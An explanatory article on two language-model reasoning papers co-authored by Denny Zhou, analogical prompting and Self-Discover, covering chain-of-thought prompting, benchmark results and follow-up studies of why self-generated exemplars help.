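# Analogical Prompting and Self-Discover: Two Papers on Language-Model Reasoning Co-authored by Denny Zhou

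## Prompting for reasoning in 2023, and Denny Zhou's part in it

Analogical prompting and Self-Discover are two techniques for getting better answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both have the model prepare its own guidance before it answers. In analogical prompting, the model first writes and solves a few related problems. In Self-Discover, it picks general problem-solving hints from a list and turns them into a plan for a whole type of task. Researchers at Google DeepMind published analogical prompting with Stanford University in October 2023, and Self-Discover with the University of Southern California in February 2024. Denny Zhou, who led Google DeepMind's reasoning team at the time, co-authored both papers.

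### Exemplars and chains of thought

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text it responds to is its prompt, and researchers who work on prompting change the prompt without changing the model. They can add exemplars, which are worked examples with a question, some reasoning and an answer. In a process called in-context learning, a model given a few exemplars will often handle a new question in the same way, although its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. A model can also learn in context from examples it has just written itself, which is the idea behind analogical prompting.

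Zhou (2024), in the lecture slides *LLM Reasoning*, used a toy task to show how much the reasoning in an exemplar matters. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Elon Musk" becomes "nk". A model got "Barack Obama" wrong when given two exemplars with only names and results, but right when given one that spelled out the steps. Zhou traced the idea to a 2017 DeepMind paper by Ling and colleagues, who trained a model from scratch to solve maths problems through small steps in ordinary language. Large models could be prompted to work this way without such training.

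A chain of thought, or CoT, is the series of reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. Two common ways to get one are few-shot CoT and 0-shot CoT. Suppose the question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. A few-shot CoT prompt starts with solved problems. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution shows that the cans hold 6 balls, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. The cafeteria question follows, and the model answers in the same style: 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. A 0-shot CoT prompt has no solved problems, only the cafeteria question and the words "Let's think step by step."

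Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, the analogical prompting paper, put the difference more formally. A prompting method is a function φ that turns a problem x into an input text φ(x), from which the model generates a solution ŷ = LLM(φ(x)). With plain 0-shot prompting, φ(x) is just x. For 0-shot CoT it is x plus a general instruction. For few-shot CoT it is a series of K exemplars, each made up of a problem, a rationale and an answer, with x at the end:

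[x₁][r₁][a₁] … [x_K][r_K][a_K][x]

On this view, the search for a better prompting method is a search for a better φ, with the model held fixed.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect written steps to help. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, and this depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it must produce output. Each written step gives the network another pass over what it has already worked out. Zhou and three colleagues proved that, by writing intermediate steps, a transformer of modest depth can solve inherently serial problems that a transformer answering directly would need enormous depth to solve, or could not solve at all.

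In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain-of-thought prompting gave strong gains mainly on tasks involving mathematics or logic, and much smaller gains elsewhere.

### The problem with both kinds of prompt

"Think step by step" is easy to write and can be used with any question, but it gives the model very little guidance. The prompt is the same for a programming problem that calls for a particular algorithm as for a simple arithmetic problem. Exemplars give far more detail, so few-shot CoT generally does better. But someone has to write them, with correct reasoning, for every new kind of task. They are also usually fixed, so a geometry question may follow three worked examples about shopping.

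Researchers had already tried to fix the mismatch by retrieval: searching a dataset of solved problems for those most similar to the new one and placing them in the prompt. Retrieval makes the exemplars relevant, but it requires a labelled dataset. Yasunaga and colleagues proposed that the model write relevant exemplars itself, to avoid both the labour and the need for a dataset.

Zhou gave some background to that proposal in slides from April 2024. Developers had by then fine-tuned chat models on prompts and answers from many tasks, which is called instruction tuning. Zhou described it as storing one huge many-shot prompt in the model's weights, which is why a chatbot can respond to a request without any exemplars. Zero-shot use was still less accurate than few-shot use. If these models follow instructions, Zhou asked, why not instruct them to generate the related examples themselves?

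In *SELF-DISCOVER*, Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024) objected that each existing technique builds in one assumption about how to tackle every problem. (The first author is Pei Zhou, not Denny Zhou.) Chain-of-thought prompting is based on the assumption that working in sequential steps is enough. In the earlier least-to-most prompting, the model breaks a problem into easier subproblems and solves them in order, which works better than chain-of-thought prompting on tasks that can be broken down this way. Pei Zhou and colleagues argued that every task has its own underlying structure, and that the model should work out which combination of strategies suits it. They also wanted to do this without labelled examples.

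The same 2024 slides report two results that suggest caution about both ideas. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by more than 20 points when researchers added irrelevant sentences, and models did worse when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Text that a model adds to its own context can therefore make its answers worse if that text is wrong or irrelevant.

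### Baselines and benchmarks

The two papers and later work use several baselines: 0-shot CoT, few-shot CoT, retrieved exemplars (described above), self-consistency and Plan-and-Solve. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for one question and takes the most common answer. In an example of Zhou's, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. Three sampled responses give $18, $26 and $18, so the answer is $18. The method is effective but takes a lot of computation, since ten samples require ten calls to the model. Plan-and-Solve takes less. It prompts the model to write a plan and then carry it out, but gives no hints about what the plan should contain.

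The benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers or automatic checks, are as follows.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Elementary maths word problems | Analogical prompting |
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics competitions | Both; Self-Discover uses a sample of 200 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming problems from 2023, at the site's level A; a program must pass every test case | Analogical prompting |
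| BIG-Bench | A large, varied collection of language-model tasks; the paper uses reasoning tasks, such as logical and temporal ones | Analogical prompting |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks covering algorithms and arithmetic, language understanding, world knowledge and multilingual reasoning | Self-Discover |
| Thinking for Doing (T4D) | Social situations in which the model must infer what people have in mind and choose an action | Self-Discover |

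Yasunaga and colleagues chose recent Codeforces problems so that the models were less likely to have met the solutions in training. Self-Discover used benchmarks that some of its co-authors had helped create. Denny Zhou, Quoc Le and Ed Chi had co-authored the 2022 paper that introduced BBH, and Pei Zhou had led the paper that introduced T4D. This is common in the field and does not make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to value tests by other groups.

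### Zhou's role

Zhou founded and led the reasoning team in Google Brain, according to Zhou's Google Research staff profile. Google Brain became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, and the team moved with it. Zhou's homepage lists publications going back two decades, with work on learning from partly labelled data and on crowdsourcing before the work on language models.

Three papers from the team shaped much of the later work. Jason Wei was first author and Zhou last on the chain-of-thought prompting paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Xuezhi Wang led the self-consistency paper, again with Zhou last, and the method raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Zhou was first author on the least-to-most prompting paper. On the last-letter task, chain-of-thought prompting broke down on lists of four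 or more words when the exemplars had only two or three. Least-to-most prompting let models handle the longer lists by decomposing the problem. The self-consistency and least-to-most papers both appeared at ICLR 2023, another of the main conferences.

Denny Zhou seems to have had a larger role in the first of the two later papers than in the second. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* appeared at ICLR 2024 with eight authors. Michihiro Yasunaga, of Stanford and Google DeepMind, is listed first. Zhou is listed last, the place machine-learning papers usually give to a senior researcher, and is one of three authors with a contact address on the paper. Self-Discover appeared at NeurIPS 2024 with ten authors. Denny Zhou is eighth and is not among the contacts, who are Pei Zhou, Swaroop Mishra and Huaixiu Steven Zheng. Xinyun Chen and Ed Chi also worked on both papers.

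The talks fit that reading. Zhou presented analogical prompting at some length in April 2024 and attributed its success to the model generating different examples for different problems. The talk's closing summary lists recalling related questions among the useful reasoning strategies, along with decomposition and self-debugging. Zhou lectured on reasoning again on 9 September 2024, in a Berkeley course on AI agents, according to the course notes *Lecture 01* (2024). In a Stanford lecture on 29 April 2025, Zhou (2025, *LLM Reasoning*) presented analogical prompting as a case of combining retrieval with reasoning, where the model retrieves from its own memory, and ranked the combination above reasoning alone. Self-Discover does not appear in the summary of either the April 2024 or the Stanford slides.

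Zhou appears to have since left Google. In late June 2026, the trade newsletter item *Google DeepMind has lost six researchers to Meta, OpenAI, and Anthropic* (Drecksler, 2026) reported that Zhou had moved to Meta about four months earlier. Neither company announced the move, and the only visible sign of it was a changed job title on LinkedIn.

### From prompting to training

By the time of the Stanford lecture, Zhou had become openly sceptical of prompting as a way to get models to reason. He granted that it was simple and worked, but said that "prompting approaches are actually weird", because nobody who asks another person a question first shows them similar solved problems or ends by telling them to think step by step.

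Part of the argument came from Zhou's work with Xuezhi Wang on models given no special prompt. Take the question: I have 3 apples and my dad has 2 more than me, so how many do we have in total? The model's top-ranked response was "5 apples", which is wrong. Some lower-ranked responses worked through the steps and reached 8, and the model put much higher probability on the final answer in those cases. The model already had the ability, but its default output didn't show it. A prompt can bring out such a response, and training can make it the default.

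Zhou favoured reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. In each cycle, the model generates solutions to many problems, a checker marks them, and an update to the weights makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Zhou held that a reliable checker matters more than the choice of learning algorithm, and conceded that many tasks have no automatic check. In a lecture example that shows why checking matters, Google's Gemini 2.0 in its thinking mode was asked to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once. It used the fact that 2025 is 45 squared and built two expressions worth 45. The arithmetic is right, but the solution leaves out the 6.

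Both papers are now dated, because they tested models from 2023 or earlier. Yasunaga and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and Pei Zhou and colleagues used the same families plus Llama 2. Developers now train leading models to reason before they answer without being shown examples or told to, so a prompt has less to add.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less the generic instruction to think step by step now helps, but did not test exemplars or plans. The team, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave models 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and ran every question 25 times per condition. Among models without built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with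 telling them to answer immediately. But the number of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly in all 25 runs fell by 17.2%, because the longer responses introduced errors on questions it otherwise got right every time.

For models with built-in reasoning, the instruction changed average accuracy only slightly. Accuracy rose by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20 to 80% longer.

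## Analogical prompting: the model writes its own examples

In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Polya (1957) listed questions for people to ask themselves while working on a problem. He divided the work into four stages: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back at the result. One of the planning questions is "Do you know a related problem?" Others are about whether the related problem has the same unknown, and whether its result or method could be used. Polya advised anyone still stuck to try solving a related problem first, such as a more general, more special or analogous one.

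Yasunaga and colleagues turned Polya's question into an instruction for a language model. People who face a new problem often recall similar ones they have solved. A large model is trained on many solved problems, so it may be able to write out useful ones when prompted.

### The prompt

An analogical prompt has three parts. It opens with the problem. Next comes an instruction to recall three relevant and distinct problems, describe each one and explain its solution. The last part is an instruction to solve the original problem. The model does all of this in a single response. (A user could also collect the exemplars separately and put them in a second prompt, but that takes more calls.)

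One of the paper's examples is a probability question. An airline sets aside three steak meals and three fish meals for a crew of six and hands them out at random. What is the probability that both pilots get fish? The model began by writing and solving problems about drawing balls and marbles. These have nothing to do with airlines, but the calculation is of the same kind, because each draw leaves fewer items for the next. The model then turned to the meals. The first pilot gets fish with probability 3/6. That leaves two fish meals among five, so the second pilot gets fish with probability 2/5, and the answer is

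3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

It is easy to mistakenly treat the two meals as independent, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A worked example in which the numbers shrink after the first draw makes this mistake less likely.

In the notation used earlier, few-shot CoT puts the exemplars in the input text φ(x). In analogical prompting φ(x) contains only the problem x and the instructions. The exemplars come at the start of the output, before the rationale r and answer a for the original problem:

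[x′₁][r′₁][a′₁] … [x′_K][r′_K][a′_K][r][a]

By the time the model starts on r, its own exemplars are in its context, much as if a person had put them in the prompt. Write E for the block of exemplars and y for the final solution. The probability of the whole response is then

P(E, y | φ(x)) = P(E | φ(x)) × P(y | φ(x), E)

In few-shot CoT, a person chooses E and the model only has to produce y. Analogical prompting also requires the model to produce a good E, and the model conditions its solution on E even if E is poor.

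The instruction can be much shorter than the one in the paper. In the 2024 slides, Zhou asked for the area of a square with vertices at (−2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, −6) and (−6, −2), and added only "Recall a related problem, and then solve this one." The model recalled the problem of finding the distance between two points and stated the formula. It applied the formula to the first two vertices, got a side length of √32, and squared it to get the correct area, 32.

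The same square problem appears in course slides from Princeton NLP, the university's language-processing group, which was still teaching the method in spring 2026. In the slides, the self-generated exemplar is a square with a side of 5 and an area of 25. Both exemplars are relevant, but the distance formula is more useful because it shows how to find the side, which is the hard step. The exemplar in the slides shows only the easy last step of computing the area from the side.

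Even with the right formula, the model in Zhou's example needed a little luck to get the right answer, because it never checked that the two vertices it picked share a side. They do, but if it had picked (−2, 2) and (−2, −6), which are opposite corners 8 apart, squaring the distance would have given 64.

The method also differs from the advice that inspired it. Polya had in mind a related problem "solved before", whose solution the reader could trust. A model told to recall a problem may instead invent one and solve it, possibly wrongly. The prompt also omits Polya's fourth stage, looking back to check the result. Yasunaga and colleagues examined 100 solutions by hand to assess the exemplars, and Qin, Xia and colleagues later asked in *Relevant or Random* whether the exemplars need to be relevant.

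### How many exemplars, and how different

The instruction asks for distinct exemplars because some models tend to write nearly the same one several times, which adds no information and can mislead the model when it reaches the original problem. The exemplars should also differ from the original problem. Otherwise, the model may attempt that problem first and treat its attempt as a solved example. On MATH, asking for distinct exemplars raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 35.2% to 37.3%.

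The number of exemplars made a similar difference. GPT-3.5 scored 34.8% on MATH with one self-generated exemplar and 37.3% with three. Yasunaga and colleagues found that three to five worked best, and suggest that a model with only one exemplar relies on it too heavily. This is plausible, because a single example doesn't show which of its features matter. If three problems about balls, marbles and cards all use the same calculation, it is easier to identify the calculation as the part that matters.

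Few-shot CoT with five fixed exemplars scored 34.9% on the same benchmark. Analogical prompting was no better than this with one exemplar, and only 0.3 points ahead without the request for distinct problems. Nearly all of its advantage on MATH therefore depended on the number of exemplars and the request for distinct problems. Someone using few-shot CoT could also test different exemplars and keep the best, though that would take more work than changing a line in an instruction.

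### A tutorial first, for code

Self-generated exemplars are less dependable for programming. Two programming problems can read alike but need different algorithms, and a model that has just written code for one may carry over details that don't fit the other. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore made a second version of the prompt for Codeforces. The model first names the problem's core algorithm or concept and writes a short tutorial on it, which the paper calls "knowledge". It then writes the exemplars and solves the original problem.

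In the paper's example, the algorithm is the prefix product, a running product of the numbers in a sequence. It suits tasks such as cutting a sequence of ones and twos into two parts with equal products. For the sequence 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, the running products are 2, 4, 4, 8 and 16. The whole sequence multiplies to 16, so each part must multiply to 4, and the first place to cut is after the second number. A program that keeps the running products finds this cut in one pass, while one that multiplies out both parts for every possible cut needs far more computation and may run out of time on a long sequence. A tutorial on prefix products is useful for many such problems, even when they describe different situations.

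The model writes the tutorial before the exemplars because, once it has named the algorithm, it can write exemplars that use the same one. If it writes the exemplars first, it is more likely to choose problems that merely share some words with the original. This argument is reasonable, but the experiment by Yasunaga and colleagues hardly supports it. GPT-3.5 solved 15% of the problems on the first try with the tutorial first, and 14% with the tutorial after the exemplars. The test set had only 50 problems, each run twice, so the difference is one run out of 100.

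### Results

The main comparison is with few-shot CoT, which used five exemplars for the maths benchmarks and three for the others.

| Benchmark | Model | Version of the prompt | Analogical prompting | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | Exemplars | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| MATH | GPT-3.5 | Exemplars | 37.3% | 34.9% |
| Codeforces, first try | GPT-4 | Tutorial and exemplars | 19% | 17% |
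| Codeforces, within ten tries | GPT-4 | Tutorial and exemplars | 37% | 31% |
| Codeforces, within ten tries | GPT-3.5 | Exemplars only | 25% | 27% |
| BIG-Bench, temporal sequences | GPT-3.5 | Exemplars | 57.6% | 58.0% |

In maths, analogical prompting beat few-shot CoT by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH. GSM8K's word problems resemble one another, so a fixed set of exemplars already suits most of them. MATH covers algebra, geometry, probability and other subjects, and no fixed set of five can suit them all. The larger gain on MATH fits Zhou's view that the method works by varying the exemplars from problem to problem. Both gains are modest, but the method achieved them without hand-written solutions.

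On Codeforces, analogical prompting's lead with GPT-4 is one problem out of 50 on the first try and about three within ten tries, where a problem counts as solved if any of the ten programs passes every test. The lead may be larger with ten tries because the model writes a new tutorial and new exemplars each time, and so covers a wider range of approaches. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 also wrote new exemplars on every try, and without a tutorial it did slightly worse than with few-shot CoT. With so few problems, neither result is secure.

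The five BIG-Bench tasks are quite different from one another:

- word sorting, which means putting a list of words in alphabetical order;
- logical deduction with five objects, where the model works out their order from clues;
- temporal sequences, where it works out from a person's day when they could have gone somewhere;
- reasoning about coloured objects, with questions about a described set of items;
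- formal fallacies, where it decides whether an argument is valid.

Analogical prompting beat 3-shot CoT on all of these except temporal sequences, where the two nearly tied. This is evidence that the method also works in subjects without textbook exercises. Questions such as who was free to visit the museum at 4 p.m. have no standard body of solved problems, yet the model's own exemplars worked about as well as hand-written ones.

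In the abstract of the first version, from October 2023, Yasunaga and colleagues reported an average accuracy gain of 5% across the tasks. The final version gives 4%. Both figures are well above the gain over few-shot CoT on the two maths benchmarks, which are the best known of the set.

The paper's appendix includes a test of the method combined with self-consistency. Each sampled response then has its own exemplars and chain of thought. One bad set of exemplars need not spoil the final answer, since the other responses can outvote it. But compute use rises quickly, because every sample includes three extra problems and their solutions.

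### Generating exemplars or retrieving them

Retrieval is a stronger baseline than a fixed set of exemplars because retrieved exemplars, like self-generated ones, suit the question, and they come with correct solutions. Yasunaga and colleagues compared self-generated exemplars with retrieved ones on GSM8K, using four older OpenAI models: text-curie-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

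The better method depended on the model. With text-davinci-001, retrieved exemplars gave 11% accuracy and self-generated ones 9%. With text-davinci-003, self-generated exemplars gave 61% and retrieved ones 57%. Retrieved solutions are correct however weak the model is, but a model that gets nine in ten of these problems wrong will probably also make mistakes in the exemplars it writes. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and it can write an exemplar that fits the question more closely than the nearest match in a dataset. GSM8K also favours retrieval because it comes with thousands of solved problems of the same kind. Most tasks don't, so the four-point lead understates how useful self-generated exemplars are.

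The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Yasunaga and colleagues had to show the text-davinci models how to generate exemplars, so the method still used hand-made examples on these models. Second, the models differ in more than strength or size. According to the blog post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by a supervised method called FeedME and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of responses guide the training. The later model's better exemplars may be due as much to that training as to scale.

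Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the comparison. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that all four models would become unavailable on 4 January 2024. Its *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the paper's main models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4.

*Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* provides some evidence from newer models. It reports tests on linguistic puzzles, in which a model has to work out from a handful of examples how to translate a language with very few written resources. A model first generated analogous exemplars, and the solving model then received them together with the puzzle's own examples. Compared with chain-of-thought approaches, this improved GPT-4o's performance by as much as 8.1% and Llama-3.1-405B's by 5.9%. These gains are larger than the ones on GSM8K and MATH, perhaps because a puzzle about an unfamiliar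 language leaves more room for improvement.

The exemplars in that study also helped when a weaker multilingual model wrote them, which complicates the lesson from the text-davinci models. The model that writes the exemplars needs relevant knowledge, in this case of how languages resemble one another, but it does not have to be the best at solving the problem.

### Limits of the method

Yasunaga and colleagues named three limits of their method. The most practical is that an analogical response is longer than a 0-shot CoT response, because the model writes several solved problems before solving the user's. The exemplars that few-shot CoT supplies in the input become part of the output. Models read a prompt in parallel but write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the user waits longer, and providers generally charge more for output than for input.

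The method also depends on the strength of the model. A model that hasn't learned anything relevant to a problem has nothing useful to recall, and the GSM8K results with text-davinci-001 show that generating examples can then work less well than retrieving them. This limits the method's usefulness, since weaker models most need help.

The last limit is that the method is sensitive to wording, as prompting methods are in general. For example, most of its lead on MATH came from adding a short request for distinct problems to the instruction.

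## Why self-written examples help

The exemplars in analogical prompting might help because they are relevant to the problem, because their solutions are correct, or because writing them prepares the model, whatever they contain. Yasunaga and colleagues checked the exemplars by hand for relevance and correctness on 50 problems that the model had solved and 50 that it had failed. The exemplars were both relevant and correct for 35 of the solved problems and 28 of the failed ones. The link is weak, and a difference of seven in samples this small could easily be chance. The model solved 15 problems even though its exemplars were irrelevant or wrong.

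This kind of check also can't separate the effect of the exemplars from the difficulty of the problem. When a problem is easy, the model is more likely to solve it and more likely to write a correct exemplar for it. To find out which property matters, an experiment would have to vary the exemplars while keeping the problems the same.

### Relevant and random exemplars

Qin and colleagues did this by editing the instruction. They told GPT-3.5 to recall relevant problems, problems that were "n/a" (not applicable) to the question, or random problems of various kinds, and left the rest of the prompt nearly unchanged. They drew three samples of 500 problems from each maths benchmark and also used five BBH tasks of the same kinds as in the original paper.

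| Exemplars the prompt asked for | BBH (average of five tasks) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 63.2% | 71.5% | 33.3% |
| Not applicable | 61.9% | 75.5% | 36.1% |
| Random, same type as the question | 60.4% | 75.1% | 36.3% |
| Random, any other type | 56.4% | 76.3% | 34.1% |
| Random biology questions | 61.7% | 75.3% | 34.6% |

Relevant exemplars gave the best results on BBH, both on average and on three of the five tasks, but the worst in maths. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 did better after explaining photosynthesis than after solving similar word problems. This result is fairly solid, since relevant exemplars came last in all three samples. On MATH, the biology questions led by only 1.3 points, and the lead reversed slightly in one sample.

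The model did follow the instructions. Qin and colleagues scored how close each exemplar was in meaning to the question, with 1 the closest. On GSM8K, relevant exemplars averaged 0.54 and biology exemplars averaged 0.06. The most similar problems in the benchmark's own training set scored 0.65, not far above the model's relevant exemplars.

The experiment has no condition without exemplars, because Qin and colleagues relied on the original paper for that comparison. It can rank kinds of exemplar, but it can't show whether biology questions help with maths or poor relevant exemplars lower accuracy. The irrelevant kinds also differ in more than relevance. On the temporal-sequences task, GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% with biology questions and 44.3% with random problems of any non-reasoning type, such as how to bake cookies.

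### Correct and incorrect solutions

Qin and colleagues suspected that relevant exemplars did badly in maths because the model made mistakes when writing them. One MATH problem is to find pairs of digits A and B such that AAA + BBB = 666 in base 7. As a relevant exemplar, GPT-3.5 wrote a problem about an unknown base in which two three-digit numbers add up to 777, and to 888 once the digits of one are reversed. This is on topic but has no solution. Reversing a three-digit number in base b changes it by a multiple of b² − 1. The change from 777 to 888 is b² + b + 1, which is not a multiple of b² − 1 in any base large enough to have a digit 8. The random exemplar for the same question was about drawing two red marbles from a bag, which is much easier to get right.

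A hand check of 50 MATH exemplars of each type supported the suspicion. It found that 62% of the relevant exemplars were correct, compared with 72% of the "not applicable" ones and 86% of the random maths problems. A model asked for a problem similar to a hard one tends to write another hard problem, which it is more likely to get wrong.

To test whether correctness was the cause, Qin and colleagues copied the examples from GPT-3.5's responses into a new prompt and changed the answers. One version used GPT-4's answers, which were mostly right, and another used random numbers.

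| Benchmark | Pasted exemplars | GPT-3.5's own answers | GPT-4's answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Relevant | 71.2% | 75.2% | 70.0% |
| GSM8K | Not applicable | 73.8% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | Random maths | 72.0% | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| MATH | Relevant | 37.0% | 44.4% | 36.0% |
| MATH | Not applicable | 39.8% | 41.2% | 38.0% |
| MATH | Random maths | 39.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |

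Better answers improved the scores in every row. Qin and colleagues concluded that accuracy is the key factor rather than relevance, but the MATH figures don't fit their conclusion about relevance. With GPT-4's answers, relevant exemplars went from last place to first, 3.2 points ahead of the next best. Relevance seems to help on MATH once the answers are right. On GSM8K it made no difference, perhaps because those problems need no special technique that a similar example could teach. The MATH lead is not secure, though, because it amounts to 16 problems if the test used one sample of 500, as the rounding of the figures suggests.

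Random answers lowered scores by only 1 to 3.6 points, which suggests that accuracy is not decisive and limits the first half of the claim. One reason for the small drop is that many of the answers were already wrong, so a random number made them no worse. Another is that changing the final number seems to leave the reasoning above it intact. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that models are more sensitive to errors in an exemplar's intermediate steps than to an error in its final answer.

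Faulty reasoning steps may still have useful properties. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) examined exemplars with invalid reasoning and found that their steps still came in a sensible order and used the numbers and names from the exemplar's own question. An exemplar about photosynthesis can have both properties, so it can show a model how to lay out an answer even if it isn't relevant to the next problem.

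Qin and colleagues then tried a method that needs less computation. GPT-3.5 wrote a few random problems once, a person checked the solutions, and the same set went into every prompt. Accuracy over the two benchmarks averaged 56.3% with maths exemplars and 56.4% with biology exemplars, against 52.4% for ordinary analogical prompting. Replacing the answers with random ones lowered both averages by about five points, a larger drop than in the earlier test, as one would expect when all the original answers are correct.

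The near-tie between maths and biology exemplars is less striking than it looks because it averages two opposite results. Biology exemplars were 2.2 points ahead on GSM8K and 1.9 behind on MATH. Also, two of the five printed biology exemplars are calculations, one of the probability that a plant has white flowers and the other of the number of fish in a pond after six monthly doublings.

The cheaper method is few-shot CoT with exemplars drafted by a model. Its success seems to conflict with the original paper, where fixed exemplars did worse than self-generated ones on MATH. The two teams used different fixed exemplars and test samples, and OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 over time. Any of these could explain the conflict.

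Five other models also scored highest on GSM8K with the fixed, checked sets and lowest with relevant exemplars. Llama-2-70b scored 56.1% with the checked biology set and 45.1% with relevant exemplars, while GPT-4o-mini scored 94.5% and 90.7%. Relevant exemplars also came last on tests of common sense, short programs and graduate-level science, which makes BBH the exception. In a more direct test, Qin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for correct exemplars that were either similar to the question or different from it. It scored 80.3% with similar ones and 80.6% with different ones, so at least on grade-school maths, relevance adds nothing when the exemplars are correct.

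### Writing exemplars or reading them

*Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026) argues that the benefit comes from creating the exemplar, and that neither property is the main cause. The study compared three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model saw only the question. In the same-pass condition, it wrote one similar problem with its answer and then answered the question, in a single response. In the pasted condition, the exemplar came from a separate prompt and was then pasted into a new prompt with the question.

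| Model | GSM8K: zero-shot | Same pass | Pasted | MATH: zero-shot | Same pass | Pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 57.9% | 49.1% | 33.3% | 39.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 54.6% | 50.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.0% | 41.2% | 36.5% | 34.4% | 38.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7% | 35.2% | 33.6% | 25.3% | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1% | 16.5% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 12.9% | 9.9% |

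The same-pass condition performed best in all ten comparisons. Pasted exemplars usually added little, though for GPT-4.1 on MATH they gave about two-thirds of the gain.

Llama-3.1-8B scored at most 16.5% on GSM8K here, compared with 74.8% with relevant exemplars in the experiments by Qin and colleagues. The scores here are so low because the prompts told the models to give only the final answer "without any solution", and the exemplars had no working either. For example, a model asked how many ways there are to put 5 distinct balls into 3 distinct boxes might first write that 4 balls go into 2 boxes in 16 ways, and would then have to answer 243 without writing any steps.

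This is a different method from analogical prompting, in which the model explains every solution. Gwak and colleagues banned working on purpose, to isolate the effect of writing an exemplar. But a model that can't write out its steps may benefit from almost any extra text, which gives the network more passes over the problem. Their follow-up tests suggest that this accounts for much of the effect:

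- **Meaningless text.** When Llama-3.3-70B wrote 50 random letters in place of an exemplar, it scored 33.8% on GSM8K. That is nearly half of the gain from writing a real one.
- **Copying.** When models copied out the pasted exemplar before answering, GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 35.9% on MATH and Gemini from 36.3% to 37.8%. Copying involves no invention, yet it closed about two-thirds of the gap to the same-pass condition.
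- **Stated purpose.** When the exemplar came with a note on why the model had created it, Llama-3.3-70B scored 41.6% on GSM8K with pasted exemplars. Without such notes it scored only 35.2% in the same-pass condition.

Gwak and colleagues also tested whether same-pass exemplars lead to higher accuracy simply because they are better exemplars. They pasted the exact exemplars that GPT-4o had written in the same pass into a new prompt. Accuracy was 52.2% on GSM8K and 33.7% on MATH, below the same-pass scores. On GSM8K, however, the pasted exemplars kept about half of the gain over zero-shot, so their content did matter there.

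Self-written examples may help partly because they repeat much of the question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that giving a model the same prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 tests, with no losses, when the model did not reason before answering. When it did reason first, repetition had little or no effect. These models process text from left to right, so the early words of a question can't draw on the later ones, but every word of a second copy can draw on the whole of the first. A model that writes a near-copy of the question with new numbers may get some of the same benefit.

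The gain from writing exemplars shrank in the same way. When Gwak and colleagues allowed chain-of-thought reasoning on MATH, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% zero-shot and 76.6% in the same-pass condition. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 78.2% to 79.1%. Pasted exemplars lowered GPT-4o-mini's score to 72.9%, so writing exemplars still worked better than reading them, but it improved on using none by about one point.

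Other experiments that let the model write out its reasoning found no advantage in having it write the exemplars in the same response. Yasunaga and colleagues described single-pass and separate generation as comparable, without giving figures. In Qin and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 71.5% when it wrote relevant exemplars in the same response and 71.2% when they pasted its exemplars into a new prompt. Llama-2-70b did far better with pasted exemplars, scoring 56.2% against 45.1%. In the linguistic puzzles described earlier, exemplars helped even when a different model had written them. Writing the exemplars therefore seems to matter mainly for models that have no other chance to write out their reasoning.

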